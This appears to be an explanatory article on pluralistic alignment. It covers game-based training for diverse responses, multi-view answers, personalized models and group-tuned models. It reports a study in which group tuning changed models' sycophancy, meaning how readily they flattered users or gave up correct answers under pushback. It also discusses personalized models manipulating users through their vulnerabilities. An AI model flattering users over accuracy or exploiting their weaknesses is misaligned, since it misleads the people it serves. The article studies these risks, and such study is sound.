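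To meet this guarantee, a model must at least sometimes include any response that more than 1/(k + 1) of users like best. With two responses the cutoff is 33%, so the model may leave out B. With three it is 25%, so B must sometimes appear. Nash learning can fail here, because a policy that always answers A will offer three copies of A. Cai and Zheng instead propose training the policy in a game with k + 1 players, where a player wins if the user prefers its response to all the others. Copying the other players' responses is therefore a poor strategy. Their guarantee assumes that the user compares every response. They suggest that a small additional model could choose for the user, but it would need information about the user's preferences.

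A single reply can also set out several views. C already compares the options, and a fuller version would explain why some families see caring for a parent at home as a duty and why others consider professional care kinder. Every user would then see N's view, regardless of the random draw. However, some people want a recommendation, which may be why 40% of each group disapproves of C.

Wu and Bodhwani argue that counting the views in a reply is the wrong test. Suppose a user asks whether a city should expand its car-free streets. People might support a broad expansion, an expansion with exemptions, or no change. A reply could contain five positions and still omit one of these, or include one that nobody holds. To check, a developer has to find out what people believe. Their main classification includes four studies of multi-view answers. All four used a whole population as the reference,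 and none tested coverage for a particular country or subgroup. A reply could therefore describe N's view in terms that M finds reasonable but that members of N would not recognize.

### A different model for each user or group

With personalization, shown in the last row of the table, the model knows who is asking and can give M and N their own favorites, so overall approval exceeds 90%. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* argues that this would serve minorities much better without making the majority worse off. It cites improvements of 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalized text. People noticed far smaller gains in PRISM-X. The benefit depends on how well the developer can learn what each person wants.

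Cost no longer rules out personalizing a model for each user. A developer can store each user's preferences in a small add-on to a common model, and the paper cites a system that serves thousands of these add-ons from a single graphics processor. Accountability is harder because auditors cannot easily check a product that behaves differently for everyone, although common rules on accuracy and safety would give them something to test.

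The most serious objection is manipulation. A model that knows a user's values and weak points could be unusually persuasive, and its owner could use it to gradually shift the user's preferences. The paper argues that a model tuned to the majority also manipulates people, by making them more alike. This argument is not very convincing, because a common default does not exploit anyone's particular vulnerabilities. The proposed safeguards are a better answer, and include letting users inspect, correct and delete what the system has learned about them.

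Personalization also raises privacy concerns, because a system might infer someone's health, politics or sexual orientation from apparently harmless preferences. If the system always tells members of N to take the parent in, they may never hear a good argument for the care home. The paper would require personalized models to keep presenting different perspectives, which would partly restore the multi-view answer.

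Training one model per group requires less information about each person, but it can widen the gaps between groups. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, tuned four small open models toward 13 groups of Americans, defined by party, gender, education, income or marital status. The training data favored each group's most common answers to survey questions. Training with DPO made the models match every group better, but the gap between the best- and worst-served groups widened for all five traits, clearly so for party, gender and marital status. For example, the models matched Democrats better than Republicans before training, and they also improved more for Democrats.

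The tuning also changed the models' sycophancy, meaning their tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. In one test, the models responded to online posts whose authors, other readers judged, had behaved badly. None of the posts clearly indicated the author's group. Models tuned toward Democrats validated the authors more, while those tuned toward Republicans validated them less. The decrease appeared in all four base models and the increase in three. But the Democratic versions also accepted the authors' accounts of events less readily and abandoned fewer correct answers when users objected. Averaging the seven measures into one score hid about half of the change.

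Zhao and colleagues caution that some of these shifts may reflect values learned from the survey, such as views on family obligations, rather than a greater willingness to please. They trained each version only once, so chance may also have contributed. Still, a developer who builds a model for N should check whether it shares N's opinions and also how it handles factual disputes and bad behavior.

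Group models also bring back majority rule within each group. Zhao and colleagues treated each group's most common answer as correct and every other answer as wrong, even when many members had chosen a different one. If 60% of N wanted the family to take the parent in and 40% preferred a care home, a model trained this way would learn only to recommend taking the parent in.
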